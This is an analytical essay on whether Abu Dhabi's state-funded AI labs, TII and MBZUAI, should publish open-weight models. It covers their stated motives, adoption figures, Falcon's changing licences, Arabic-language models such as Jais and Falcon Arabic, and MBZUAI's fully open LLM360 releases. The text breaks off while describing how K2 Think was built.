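# Should Gulf state-funded AI labs such as TII and MBZUAI release open-weight models?

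## The labs and their reasons for publishing models since 2023

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2023, two institutions funded by the Abu Dhabi government, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), have published many such models, while most of the world's strongest systems are available only through their makers' servers. Whether they should do so depends partly on who benefits, at home and abroad, and partly on the risks, because a government cannot take back a model it has published.

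### What a lab hands over

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that uses them. Training, which accounts for most of the expense, starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model on their own machines or train it a little further on their own data ("fine-tuning"), which costs far less than training a model from scratch. TII's Falcon 40B, for example, has 40 billion weights, which the institute found by training on one trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

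Developers share models to very different degrees:

| What the developer offers | What outsiders can do | What they still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access through the company's servers | Send requests and receive answers, often for a fee | The model itself; the company can change it, watch its use or cut a customer off |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it in private, fine-tune it | Knowledge of how the developer made it, and any use that the licence forbids |
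| Open weights under an open-source licence | The same, for any purpose, including resale | Knowledge of how the developer made it |
| A fully open model | Inspect the training data or data recipe, the code and the intermediate checkpoints, and repeat the training | Mainly the computing power to repeat it |

An open-source licence must meet all ten points of the standard definition, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists. Two of the points ban discrimination against persons or groups and against fields of endeavour. Apache 2.0, a common software licence, meets the definition, but a licence with a binding list of forbidden uses (an acceptable use policy) does not, even if the restrictions are reasonable.

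Releases of the kind in the table's last row are rare, and the trend is away from them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 851,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that included the data recipe.

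A lab loses control of an open-weight model once someone downloads it. Hakim Hacid, chief researcher at TII's AI centre, said in Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI* that the institute may change its terms if safety concerns arise, and that it is building tools to observe how people use Falcon. Such tools can work on a service that TII hosts, but not on copies that other people have downloaded.

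### Who owns and runs the labs

TII is a research centre inside the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), an Abu Dhabi government body. The council's secretary-general, Faisal Al Bannai, has publicly represented the Falcon models from the start. He also advises the president of the United Arab Emirates, and when Falcon 40B came out he chaired EDGE, the emirate's defence technology group. Najwa Aaraj is TII's chief executive. ATRC's commercial arm, VentureOne, is responsible for turning research into products.

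MBZUAI is Abu Dhabi's AI university. Its president, the computer scientist Eric Xing, founded the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) there in May 2025. According to MBZUAI (2026), IFM has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. It makes the K2 models and builds on LLM360, an initiative that began in 2023 to publish the whole process of training a language model, not just the result.

G42 is a company with close ties to the state. Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023) lists it among the technology firms that the Abu Dhabi government founded. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, a brother of the UAE president. He is also deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which coordinates the emirate's AI policy. G42's subsidiary Inception developed the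 Arabic model Jais with MBZUAI, and G42 itself launched the reasoning model K2 Think with the university in 2025.

The university, the institute and the company have separate staffs and brands, but they all ultimately answer to a very small group of people. That group could probably decide to publish models, or stop publishing them, without a long public debate.

The other Gulf states have released fewer open-weight models than the UAE. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority put a 7-billion-parameter preview of its Arabic model ALLaM on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0 in 2025. The Qatar Computing Research Institute released a 9-billion-parameter version of its model Fanar, also under Apache 2.0, built on Google's open-weight Gemma 2. Neither country has a record as long or as varied as Abu Dhabi's, so most of the evidence about "Gulf" labs comes from one emirate and is not a reliable guide to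 Saudi or Qatari motives.

### What officials have said, 2023 to 2026

When TII opened Falcon 40B to commercial users in May 2023, Al Bannai told Reuters, "We wanted to contribute to the community, to accelerate the use of AI." He also said that TII never sees the data of customers who run the model themselves. In the official announcement, the Abu Dhabi Media Office named researchers and small businesses as intended beneficiaries and promised transparency and accountability. It ended by citing the UAE's place in a United Nations technology ranking (37th of 166) and expressing hope that the model would boost the country's credentials as a "mainstream AI player".

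Al Bannai was franker about that last motive a year later. According to a March 2024 TIME profile, carried by Readly (2024), he reasoned before the release of a later, larger Falcon that if the model was good enough, the boost to the country's reputation would be all the return the government needed. "We were not on the map," he said of the time before Falcon, and he credited a team of 25 people with changing that. Philipp Schmid, then a researcher at Hugging Face, agreed that outsiders had not known the UAE as a place that trained models, and that this changed almost overnight.

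The launch of Falcon 2 in May 2024 had the same tone. Al Bannai said that the UAE was showing it could be a major player, and that "we can still punch way above our weight" (Reuters, *UAE releases new AI model to compete with big tech*, 2024).

By 2025 the labs were citing access and independence as well as reputation. Hacid told Rest of World that access to AI must be a right and "not a privilege of only a few", and also called open release a "strategic differentiator" for Falcon. The UAE president endorsed K2 Think on 7 September that year, just before its release and on his late predecessor's birthday. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *UAE President endorses launch of K2 Think* (2025) describes the model as "a bold statement of intent on the global stage". Heads of state do not usually endorse AI models, and the timing strongly suggests that the motive was national prestige.

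In January 2026 TII released Falcon H1R, a small reasoning model. Al Bannai cited economic growth, research leadership and "long-term technological resilience" in Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026). Aaraj gave the fullest account of TII's thinking from that period in Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*. She said openness supports transparency and collaboration while encouraging responsible adoption, and that the UAE should be a source of breakthroughs and "not just a consumer of frontier technologies". According to the article, a community of outside users also tests the models and helps improve them. In the Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026), Hacid tied Falcon's Arabic version to "sovereign AI capabilities", meaning models that a country's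 own institutions can build, run and change without a foreign supplier.

Xing made the most scientific of these arguments in September 2026, when he launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models with published weights, code and training data. He said that progress depends on the ability to "examine, build upon, and improve the technology", and that access through a company's interface is not enough. He said the most important technology of the age should be "built with the world, not kept from it". He too ended by praising the nation, as a country "that decided to build AI rather than wait for it".

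### Which reasons need openness, and which have money behind them

The labs' reasons for publishing models concern science, economic growth, sovereignty and reputation, and some require publication more than others.

Of the reasons for publishing models, the scientific one requires it most, because nobody can reproduce a training run from a description in a press release. But Xing's argument supports fully open models much more strongly than weights alone, since a researcher who has only the weights can test and fine-tune a model but cannot trace its behaviour back to the data. TII published RefinedWeb, a large dataset of cleaned web text, alongside the first Falcon models. MBZUAI has gone further and says that every K2 Horizon model comes with its data and methodology.

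The economic case is weaker. Free weights lower costs for an Emirati start-up, but they lower them equally for a start-up in Jakarta or São Paulo, and a government that cared only about domestic growth could offer its own firms cheap access to a closed model. Support for people who build in Abu Dhabi or with its institutions would tie the benefit to the emirate. When TII released Falcon 40B, it called for proposals and promised computing power to the best ones through VentureOne. This was a real commitment of a scarce resource, but calling it a grant programme may be too generous, because the announcement describes the computing power as coming "in the form of investment" and gives neither a budget nor a number of projects. Fast Company ME's *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off* reports that ATRC pledged $300 million in 2024 to the Falcon Foundation, a body for supporting open work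 on the models. The pledge is evidence of intent, but published accounts would be needed to show how much of the money reached outside developers.

Officials have stressed sovereignty more since 2025, but unlike the labs' other reasons, it does not require publication. A country that trains its own model and keeps the weights in a government data centre is just as independent of foreign suppliers as one that publishes them, perhaps more so. Publication extends that independence to others, so that a ministry in Kenya, for example, can run Falcon without asking anyone. It may also benefit the publisher indirectly, by bringing outside testing or making it easier to hire researchers who want their work to be seen. Those are good reasons to publish, but they belong with the scientific and reputational ones.

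The remaining motive is reputation, which open release serves well. Outsiders have to take an unknown lab's word for the quality of a closed model. Open weights let them test the model themselves, and in 2023 Abu Dhabi's models did well when they did. Al Bannai's account in TIME presents reputation as a sufficient motive by itself. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because it requires only the release. The other motives may still be sincere, but this suggests that releases made for attention are the most at risk if priorities change, since a lab has less reason to continue once people lose interest or a weak model would embarrass it.

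### Influence by attraction

Political scientists call this kind of gain soft power, Joseph Nye's term for getting what one wants through attraction instead of force or payment. For AI models, the idea is that developers abroad build on a free model, come to depend on its maker for the next version, and think better of the country it came from.

Several publications describe the UAE's AI strategy favourably. According to Rest of World, the UAE is using its oil wealth to gain "digital influence" and may be able to mediate between the American and Chinese technology camps. Levent Ergin of the software firm Informatica, quoted there, calls the approach "both bold and visionary" and says it supports many languages, whereas others would have everyone use American or Chinese systems. Fast Company ME calls AI a national asset and a tool of soft power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How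 the UAE Is Building a Different Model of AI Power* puts openness at the centre of a sovereign strategy in which research, regulation and deployment support one another. *The UAE's Bold Leap into the Global LLM Race* (2025), from the think tank Trends Research & Advisory, goes further and describes Falcon as "challenging industry giants" such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

This praise deserves some skepticism. Trends is based in Abu Dhabi. The outside experts quoted in Rest of World are mostly executives of software companies that sell in the region. TII has reposted both that article and the one from Fast Company ME on its website. Much of the praise is also for what the releases make possible, with few examples of how anyone has used them.

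The labs' models can earn goodwill without topping any ranking, which is a better case for publishing them than the one these articles make. MBZUAI has built models for languages other than English and Arabic, including Nanda for Hindi and Sherkala for Kazakh, according to Built In. Large American firms have limited commercial reason to build a Kazakh model, so Kazakhstan might remember a country that does. TII also supports AgriLLM, a project with the Gates Foundation to help farmers cope with climate stress.

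One reason for scepticism is that little keeps users on any one open-weight model. Peter Pugh-Jones of the data company Confluent, also in Rest of World, points out that anyone can contribute to an open project but that "support can shift quickly when something newer or better emerges", which makes it awkward to rely on for critical work. Switching between open-weight models often takes only days. Rest of World praises Falcon because engineers can swap programs without rebuilding their systems, but this makes it equally easy to switch away from Falcon. The view of the UAE as a neutral go-between also has problems, since by 2024 American officials had pressed the country to choose between American and Chinese technology and G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

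Longpre and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies of the platforms, conclude more generally that openness alone does not distribute power, because computing resources, data and expertise create hierarchies among open developers too. By the same reasoning, a state that hopes to gain power through openness has to be one of the few developers whose work others build on.

### Do people use the models?

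In May 2023 Abu Dhabi's Falcon 40B briefly took first place on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open language models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA. The Technology Innovation Institute announced the result in *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023). The *Falcon-7B* page of Epoch AI, a research group, now ranks the smaller model of that generation 240th of the 248 models it tracks. Any model from 2023 would rank low on such a list, which shows how quickly the prestige of a single release fades.

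*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), the most careful recent count of downloads, tracks about 1,500 open language models. It lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. None of the seventy is from TII or MBZUAI. (Kimi K2.5, which is on the list, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI and is unrelated to MBZUAI's K2.) To make the list for its class, a model the size of Falcon 40B would have needed more than 15.5 million downloads. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size of K2 Think V2, would have needed more than 3.4 million, which is not an especially high threshold.

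The UAE is not among the ten largest sources of model downloads in Longpre and colleagues' count by country, either since 2020 or for models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The tenth-largest source had 0.4% of downloads in the longer period and 0.2% in the shorter one, so the UAE's share was at most about that. China had 17.1% in the shorter period and the United States 15.8%. The count includes only downloads in a model's first year, to exclude those of old models that automatic software keeps fetching.

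Derived models are arguably a better test of soft power than downloads, because they show whose models other developers choose to build on. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 69% of new derivatives by February 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count, and Meta's Llama for 11%. Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report put the number of models built on Qwen above 170,000, according to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). The summary mentions popular Chinese releases and a group of Western labs that are catching up, but no Emirati lab. That omission is weak evidence on its own, because a short news item leaves out a good deal. But the platform's own spring report, Hugging Face (2026), discusses governments that back open models for sovereignty, and it names South Korea, Switzerland, the European Union and the United Kingdom, not the UAE. South Korea's programme began only in mid-2025, and by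 February 2026 three Korean models were trending on the site at the same time.

Days after K2 Horizon's release in September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, showed 1,200 downloads for the largest of its six models. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with the same listed release date, had 410,100. The comparison is slightly unfair because the index already had a seven-day score for GLM-5.3 but not for K2 Horizon, though no plausible correction would close a gap of more than 300 to one. Quality probably explains part of the gap. K2 Horizon scored 37.8 on a composite test by the firm Artificial Analysis, while GLM-5.3 scored 48.6. Lambert and Brand note that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose the best model when all open models are free. Publishing the training data as well does not seem to make up the difference,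 at least for ordinary users.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers counts once, while an automated test that downloads it every night counts every time. In the same index, Tencent's Hy4 preview had 6,400 downloads but handled 1.9 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models. Downloads on Hugging Face are also so concentrated that nearly every university lab in the world looks like a failure by this measure. According to the platform's summer 2026 figures, reported in Chinese by 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国"抄作业"* (2026), 85.6% of models never reach 200 downloads, and 1.5% of models collect 99.2% of the total.

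The labs' own evidence of uptake includes participation in a hackathon. Richard Morton, IFM's acting executive director, told Fast Company ME that a K2 Think hackathon drew more than 3,000 applicants from over 50 countries, and that the projects engaged over 500,000 "target users". The number of applicants shows interest, but the "target users" seem to be people the projects hoped to serve rather than people who use them. Hacid was more cautious in the same article, saying that the full effect would take several years.

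Middle East AI News' *Made in UAE AI model hits 100 million monthly downloads* reports on an image filter for explicit content that became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face. A firm called Falcons AI made the filter. It is not one of TII's Falcon models, so its downloads are not evidence of how widely TII's models are used.

Global totals may be a poor measure of the benefit. Hugging Face's spring report found that people mostly use models and datasets in the regions where they were developed, and often turn to the models that best represent their own languages. It also found that specialised communities keep using some models for a long time even when total downloads are modest. If that holds for the Gulf, an Arabic model could matter a great deal to the people it was made for without reaching a worldwide top ten.

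## Falcon's licences and the open Arabic models, 2023 to 2026

Most Falcon models are free to download, but what people may do with them depends on the licence. Since 2023 TII has written five licences for Falcon and has also used Apache 2.0. The terms have become much more generous to businesses, though most of the licences are still not open source.

### From royalties to a use policy

In its first licence, dated May 2023, TII (2023) let researchers and hobbyists use Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and four related models for free. Anyone who expected to earn revenue from a model had to write to TII for permission. If TII agreed, the user owed a royalty, 10% by default, on revenue from the model above $1 million a year. At the default rate, a company earning $3 million a year from a model would owe $200,000. Because TII charged the royalty on revenue rather than profit, a 5% margin would leave that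 company with a $150,000 profit before the royalty and a $50,000 loss after it.

The licence also covered more than most. If a developer trained a different model on Falcon's answers, that model counted as a derivative of Falcon and fell under the same terms. But the licence did not include a list of forbidden uses.

TII dropped the royalty within the month. On 31 May, it moved Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, citing "global demand for inclusive access to AI" (*UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free*, 2023). Permission under Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so Falcon 40B will stay open source whatever TII does with later models.

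In September 2023, TII went back to writing its own licence terms for Falcon 180B (TII, 2024). Most users paid no royalty, but a company that wanted to host the model, meaning to let customers run or fine-tune it over the internet, needed TII's permission and a separate licence. Building Falcon into a finished product, such as a customer service app, did not count as hosting. The hosting restriction mattered because many organisations could only have used the model through a hosting company. At two bytes per weight, its 180 billion weights take up about 360 gigabytes, far more than a single graphics processor of the time could hold. The licence also contains a small drafting error. It required anyone who passed the model on to pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but Section 8 is about trademarks and the hosting terms are in Section 9.

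The Falcon 180B licence also introduced an acceptable use policy, defined as the latest version on TII's website. Users must keep checking the page and follow the current version. They must also impose the policy on anyone to whom they give the model or a modified version.

TII dropped the hosting clause with Falcon 2 in May 2024, so cloud companies could offer that model freely, but it kept the changeable policy. Falcon Mamba 7B came out that August under the same terms. With Falcon 3 in December 2024, TII replaced its model-specific licences with a general one, the TII Falcon License, which covers any model that carries its notice. TII released the Falcon-H1 family under that licence in May 2025.

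| Licence | Date | Main conditions | Meets the Open Source Definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Falcon licence (7B, 40B) | May 2023 | Permission and a royalty for commercial use | No |
| Apache 2.0 (40B) | 31 May 2023 | Keep the notices and mark changes | Yes |
| Falcon 180B licence | September 2023 | Permission to host; a use policy that TII can change | No |
| Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba licences | May and August 2024 | A use policy that TII can change | No |
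| TII Falcon License (Falcon 3, Falcon-H1) | December 2024 | A use policy that TII can change | No |

TII's short *Acceptable Use Policy* for Falcon 3 (2024) forbids uses that break any applicable law, that exploit or harm minors or "living beings in any way", that spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others, or that defame, disparage or harass people. Most of this is unobjectionable, but read literally, the policy would also forbid using the model to give advice on killing locusts or to write a harsh restaurant review. TII would presumably never enforce it that way.

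TII's power to rewrite the policy is a bigger problem for a business. The licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", but only for people who follow its conditions, and one condition is obeying the current policy. In 2027, TII could add a ban that applies to a model a company has used since 2024. The licence sets no notice period and no limit on what TII may add.

### Openwashing, and the defence of use restrictions

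Alek Tarkowski discussed the Falcon 180B licence in Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023). He asked whether the release was a case of "openwashing", which means presenting a restricted product as open. He considered Meta's Llama 2 a prime example and wrote that Falcon followed a similar pattern, since TII spoke of its models as "open source or open access" while adding terms that break the open-source standard. (He also gave Apache 2.0 as Falcon 40B's original licence, although the royalty licence came first.)

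Tarkowski called TII's limits on harmful behaviour a vital innovation in licensing because they try to address some of the risks of AI, though he acknowledged that some open-source advocates reject them. He was more critical of the hosting clause, which he saw as a restriction on competition. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was already offering it to customers, apparently without being bound by the clause. The clause might therefore have protected Amazon from other hosts. This was a reasonable guess, but the two had published nothing about their arrangement that could confirm it.

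The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not make Tarkowski's distinction. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it held that Llama 2 failed both because Meta limited commercial use for some users and because it attached a use policy. It argues against use policies on the grounds that nobody can know in advance what a technology will be good for, and gives the example of the Linux kernel, which ended up in medical devices and rockets. The organisation objects even to a rule that users must follow the law, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. That objection applies to the first item in TII's policy. A journalist who used Falcon to edit an article that her government had banned would break the licence as well as the law.

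TII's approach still has some merit. A written ban gives the institute grounds to act against a company that openly misuses a model, and the power to amend the policy lets it respond to misuse that nobody foresaw. Such bans may not stop people who are determined to do harm. But TII could keep most of this benefit and burden users less if it froze each model's policy at release and applied new bans only to new models.

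Officials have often ignored the difference between open-source and open-weight models. In a November 2023 announcement about a chatbot for TAMM, Abu Dhabi's online platform for government services, the Department of Government Enablement (2023) described Falcon 180B as "open-source and royalty-free" and "based on the Apache 2.0 license". TII did start from the Apache text, but its changes mean the result is not open source. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* likewise described all Falcon models as open source and, in the same sentence, gave their licence as TII's own. According to the Technology Innovation Institute, TII's Hakim Hacid also called Falcon H1R open source when it came out in January 2026, pointing to public access through Hugging Face, though public access alone only makes a model open-weight.

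Missing training materials limit outsiders too, in addition to the licence. The European Open Source AI Index, a project with Dutch research funding, assesses models on fourteen points. According to its *Falcon* entry, last updated in September 2025, TII provides Falcon-H1's weights, a detailed model card and a preprint that describes the hardware, but no training code, no datasheet (a standard description of a dataset's origin and contents) and only a small sample of the training data. The evidence on data is weaker than the rest because it quotes documentation for earlier Falcon models. Even so, a researcher could not repeat the training of Falcon-H1 from what the index lists.

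Critics who accuse TII of openwashing have a fair objection to the label, but their argument that the licence causes harm is weaker now that TII has dropped the hosting clause. A start-up in Amman can build and sell a product based on Falcon 3 without paying TII or asking permission, and will probably never have to think about the use policy.

### Why Arabic is short of training text

Arabic has much less good training text than its number of speakers would suggest. In MENA Tech's *UAE’s flagship LLM, Jais 2, is out*, Preslav Nakov, who heads MBZUAI's natural language processing department, blamed "limited high-quality data" for the poor state of AI in Arabic. Part of the problem is that written and spoken Arabic differ. Books, laws and news reports are mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, a formal language shared across the Arab countries. TII explains in *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* that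 in daily life people speak Egyptian, Levantine, Gulf, Maghrebi or other dialects, each with its own words and grammar. A model trained on ordinary written text will tend to produce Modern Standard Arabic and misunderstand the dialects. Techmgzn adds that Arabic word order is flexible, that single words carry a lot of grammar, and that annotated examples of dialect are scarce.

Inception and MBZUAI released the first Jais model in August 2023. They made up for the shortage of Arabic text by adding English and computer code. According to Inception's *Jais-13b* model card, they had 72 billion tokens of Arabic and 279 billion of English and code. They trained on the Arabic 1.6 times and the rest once, so about 115 billion of the 394 billion training tokens, or 29%, were Arabic. Without the repetition, the share would have been 21%. They included English because a model can learn facts and patterns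 of reasoning in one language and use some of them in another. TII gives a similar reason for training Falcon-H1 Arabic on a nearly equal mix of Arabic, English and other text.

G42 presented the release as a service to Arabic speakers. Maginative's *G42's Inception Unveils Jais, A Cutting-Edge Arabic Language Model* puts their number at over 400 million and reports that the company hoped to encourage research on the language. The developers have since released three more generations of models:

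| Release | Sizes, in parameters | How the developers made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jais (August 2023) | 13 billion | From scratch |
| Jais family | 20 models, 590 million to 70 billion | Some from scratch, others from Meta's Llama 2 |
| Jais 2 (December 2025) | 8 billion and 70 billion | From scratch |
| Jais 3 (October 2026) | Six language models, 900 million to 375 billion, and a speech model | From MBZUAI's K2 Horizon |

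On paper, the Jais licences are more open than Falcon's. Inception uses Apache 2.0 for the models in its *Jais Family Model Card* and for *Jais-2-8B-Chat*. Core42, another G42 company, uses the same licence for *jais-30b-v3*, a 30-billion-parameter version.

The Apache 2.0 label is doubtful for some Jais models, though. The OSAI Index's *Jais* entry lists a 70-billion-parameter chat model as Apache 2.0 and gives its base as Llama 2. Meta's licence for Llama 2 has commercial limits and a use policy, and Inception cannot remove those conditions by relicensing the modified weights. A cautious business would choose a version that Inception trained from scratch.

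Jais 2, which MBZUAI (2025) announced as an open-weight model "built from the ground up", avoided that problem. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* (2025) puts its training data at 600 billion Arabic tokens, more than eight times what the first Jais had. For Jais 3, the developers went back to adapting an existing model, this time an Abu Dhabi model that MBZUAI had released under Apache 2.0. That removes the doubt about the base, although the licence allows developers to put different terms on what they build from it.

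Jais 3 also includes a speech model that transcribes formal Arabic and the dialects of 19 countries, handles speakers who switch into English or French, and identifies the dialect, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026). Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, also describes it as a tool for mastering dialects. Speech recognition could help with the data shortage, since people speak dialect far more than they write it and transcripts would provide new training text.

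### Falcon in Arabic, and who does the testing

TII released its first Falcon model specifically for Arabic in May 2025, when the Falcon series was at a low point. Gulf News' *UAE's Falcon Arabic AI model to outcompete Middle East rivals* noted that Falcon, which had ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard in 2023, was no longer in the top 500 and was far behind Meta in users. Arabic was a smaller field where TII could hope to lead again.

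TII built Falcon Arabic by adding 32,000 Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of a 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model, according to the newsletter item *New Arabic language model outperforms larger competitors*. With the larger vocabulary, the model breaks Arabic words into fewer pieces, so it runs faster and can handle longer documents. TII also trained it on text originally written in Arabic, not on translations. On its product page, *Falcon Arabic*, TII says the model covers Gulf, Levantine and "other major dialects".

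Falcon-H1 Arabic followed in January 2026. Techmgzn reports that the largest version ranked first on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard with a score of 75.36%, ahead of models from Meta and Alibaba with more than twice as many parameters. Public leaderboards are decent evidence because they test every model on the same questions. But developers can see many of these questions in advance, and the scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles a conversation in Moroccan dialect.

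The results for the newest models come from their makers. TII's Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, scored 84.83% on the Alyah test and beat every open model in the comparison, according to Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). Alyah covers everyday speech, figures of speech, heritage and poetry, and TII itself published it in January 2026, nine months before the model. A test for a neglected dialect is useful, but it is not surprising that TII's own model came first. MBZUAI's institute and Inception likewise ran the evaluations in which the small and medium Jais 3 models beat other open models.

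These scores come from different tests, so they don't show whether Jais or Falcon is better at Arabic. HELM Arabic, a set of tests run by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the company Arabic.AI, offers a more neutral way to compare them. Zawya's *Arabic.AI and Stanford CRFM expand Arabic AI benchmarking with HELM Arabic Enterprise* reports that Stanford and Arabic.AI have extended the tests to business tasks. Arabic.AI has a commercial interest in the field, but a university's involvement makes it harder for any one developer to choose questions that suit it.

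### Do Arabic speakers need the weights?

*Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced the model of that name on Hugging Face, where TII publishes its models' weights. However, the launch announcement in Al Bayan says the model is available through TII's Falcon Chat service and mentions neither a licence nor a download. If the service is the only way to use it, Falcon-Emirati is not an open-weight model.

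For most people that would be fine. Someone who wants help with a letter will open an app, and hardly anyone owns a computer that could run the largest Jais 3 model. But a service is not always easier to get than a download. When the first Jais came out, anyone could download it, while people who wanted to try it online had to register and wait for an invitation, according to MBZUAI's *Meet "Jais", The World's Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*.

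The owner of a service also controls how people use it. Under the November 2025 terms for its Falcon mobile app, TII owns the rights to the app's answers, though users may use them. It can suspend an account without notice if it believes the user has broken the rules or poses a risk. Users may not exploit the app commercially or give it sensitive personal data. Yet TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard* recommends Falcon-H1 Arabic for summarising medical records and analysing legal cases. A hospital could not use the app for this under these terms. With the weights, it could run the model on its own machines without any record leaving the building.

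A hospital with money can instead pay for a private installation. AI71, a company that ATRC launched in 2023, builds on Falcon and markets self-hosting to governments and other organisations that want more privacy. So confidentiality does not strictly require published weights. Publishing the weights mainly helps those who could not afford such a contract or whom suppliers would not bother to serve, such as a small clinic in Sudan or a graduate student who wants to adapt a model to Yemeni dialect.

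Outside researchers also need the weights to check a model for political and cultural bias. TII trained Falcon-Emirati on Emirati content, formal Arabic texts about the country's heritage, and synthetic text made from dialect resources. This is a sensible way to teach a dialect, but it means a government institute chose which account of the culture the model learned. Arab governments disagree about religion, borders and recent wars, and a model from one of them could easily lean towards its maker's view. With the weights, a researcher in Tunis can put a hundred questions to a fixed copy, publish the answers and let others repeat the test, whereas the owner of a hosted service can change the model between tests.

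The weights may not have to come from the Gulf. In September 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-owned company, released an Arabic model built on MiniMax-M3, an open model from China. Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026) called it the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, though such models had existed for three years. Inception had already built on Llama 2 in much the same way, and Qatar's computing institute had built on Google's Gemma 2. Developers who want a capable general model to adapt can already get one from abroad, often a better one than Gulf labs offer.

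Arabic text is harder to get. Inception and MBZUAI spent years assembling theirs, and a developer who downloads only the weights benefits from that work but cannot build on the collection itself. If a shortage of data is the main obstacle, as Nakov argues, publishing cleaned Arabic text and transcribed dialect speech, where copyright and privacy allow, would probably do more for the language than publishing another large model.

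## MBZUAI's fully open models and the K2 Think dispute, 2023 to 2026

While TII was rewriting Falcon's licences, researchers at MBZUAI were working to make public how models are made. In December 2023 they started LLM360 with colleagues at the company Petuum and several American universities. In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) called on developers to publish everything involved in a training run, including the data, code, settings, logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

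### Why science needs more than weights

They argue first that without the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether a model worked out the answer to a test question or was trained on it. Training on test questions, called contamination, inflates test scores.

A description of the data is not enough either. Meta disclosed which sources went into its first LLaMA model but not the code that processed them. Other groups trained models on an open reconstruction of that data but could not match LLaMA's scores, so something in the undisclosed steps probably mattered.

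Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes during training. For Amber, a model with 7 billion parameters, the LLM360 team shuffled 1.26 trillion tokens, divided them into 360 chunks and published 360 checkpoints. Researchers can compare the model before and after a given chunk to see how that text affected it. Amber's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell early in training and then rose, a pattern that researchers could not have found from the final weights alone.

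Amber also shows the value of open data. About 53% of its training text came from RefinedWeb, a dataset that MBZUAI's researchers could use because TII had published it alongside Falcon.

The next step was K2-65B, a much larger model that Liu, Tan and colleagues trained from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens. In *LLM360 K2* (2025), they reported that it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B with about 35% less computation. They released the exact sequence of training data, divided into pieces that correspond to the checkpoints, and put the weights and code under Apache 2.0, without the use restrictions that TII attaches to most Falcon models.

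The team also released damaged checkpoints from two training failures. Both times, the model's error jumped sharply and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint, but it let the faulty run continue for a few steps so that others could study what had gone wrong. Labs rarely publish failures of this kind, and a group planning its own training run might find them more useful than the finished model.

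Even this release was incomplete. The team saved 360 checkpoints in the main stage of training but had uploaded only 120 of them, plus 20 from a second stage, because each one took up more than 100 gigabytes.

Liu and colleagues argued that K2-65B added no safety risk because stronger open-weight models, such as Llama 3, were already available. That argument was reasonable for K2-65B, but it would not apply to a future K2 model that outperformed all other open-weight models.

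### K2 Think and the ETH Zurich critique

K2 Think, which MBZUAI and G42 launched on 9 September 2025, departed from this approach. It is a reasoning system, so it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. According to the launch material, it has only 32 billion parameters but outperformed reasoning models 20 times larger. Its developers built it on Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than on K2-65B. Alibaba has not published Qwen2.5-32B's training data.

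Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, describe four main steps. The first two change the model's weights, and the other two happen each time someone asks a question:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on long worked solutions, so that it learned to reason at length.
2. They used reinforcement learning on about 92,000 problems with checkable answers. The model tries a problem, a program checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.
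3. When a question comes in, a second model picks out the key ideas and drafts a plan, which K2 Think receives along with the question.
4. K2 Think writes three answers, and a second model compares them and chooses the best.

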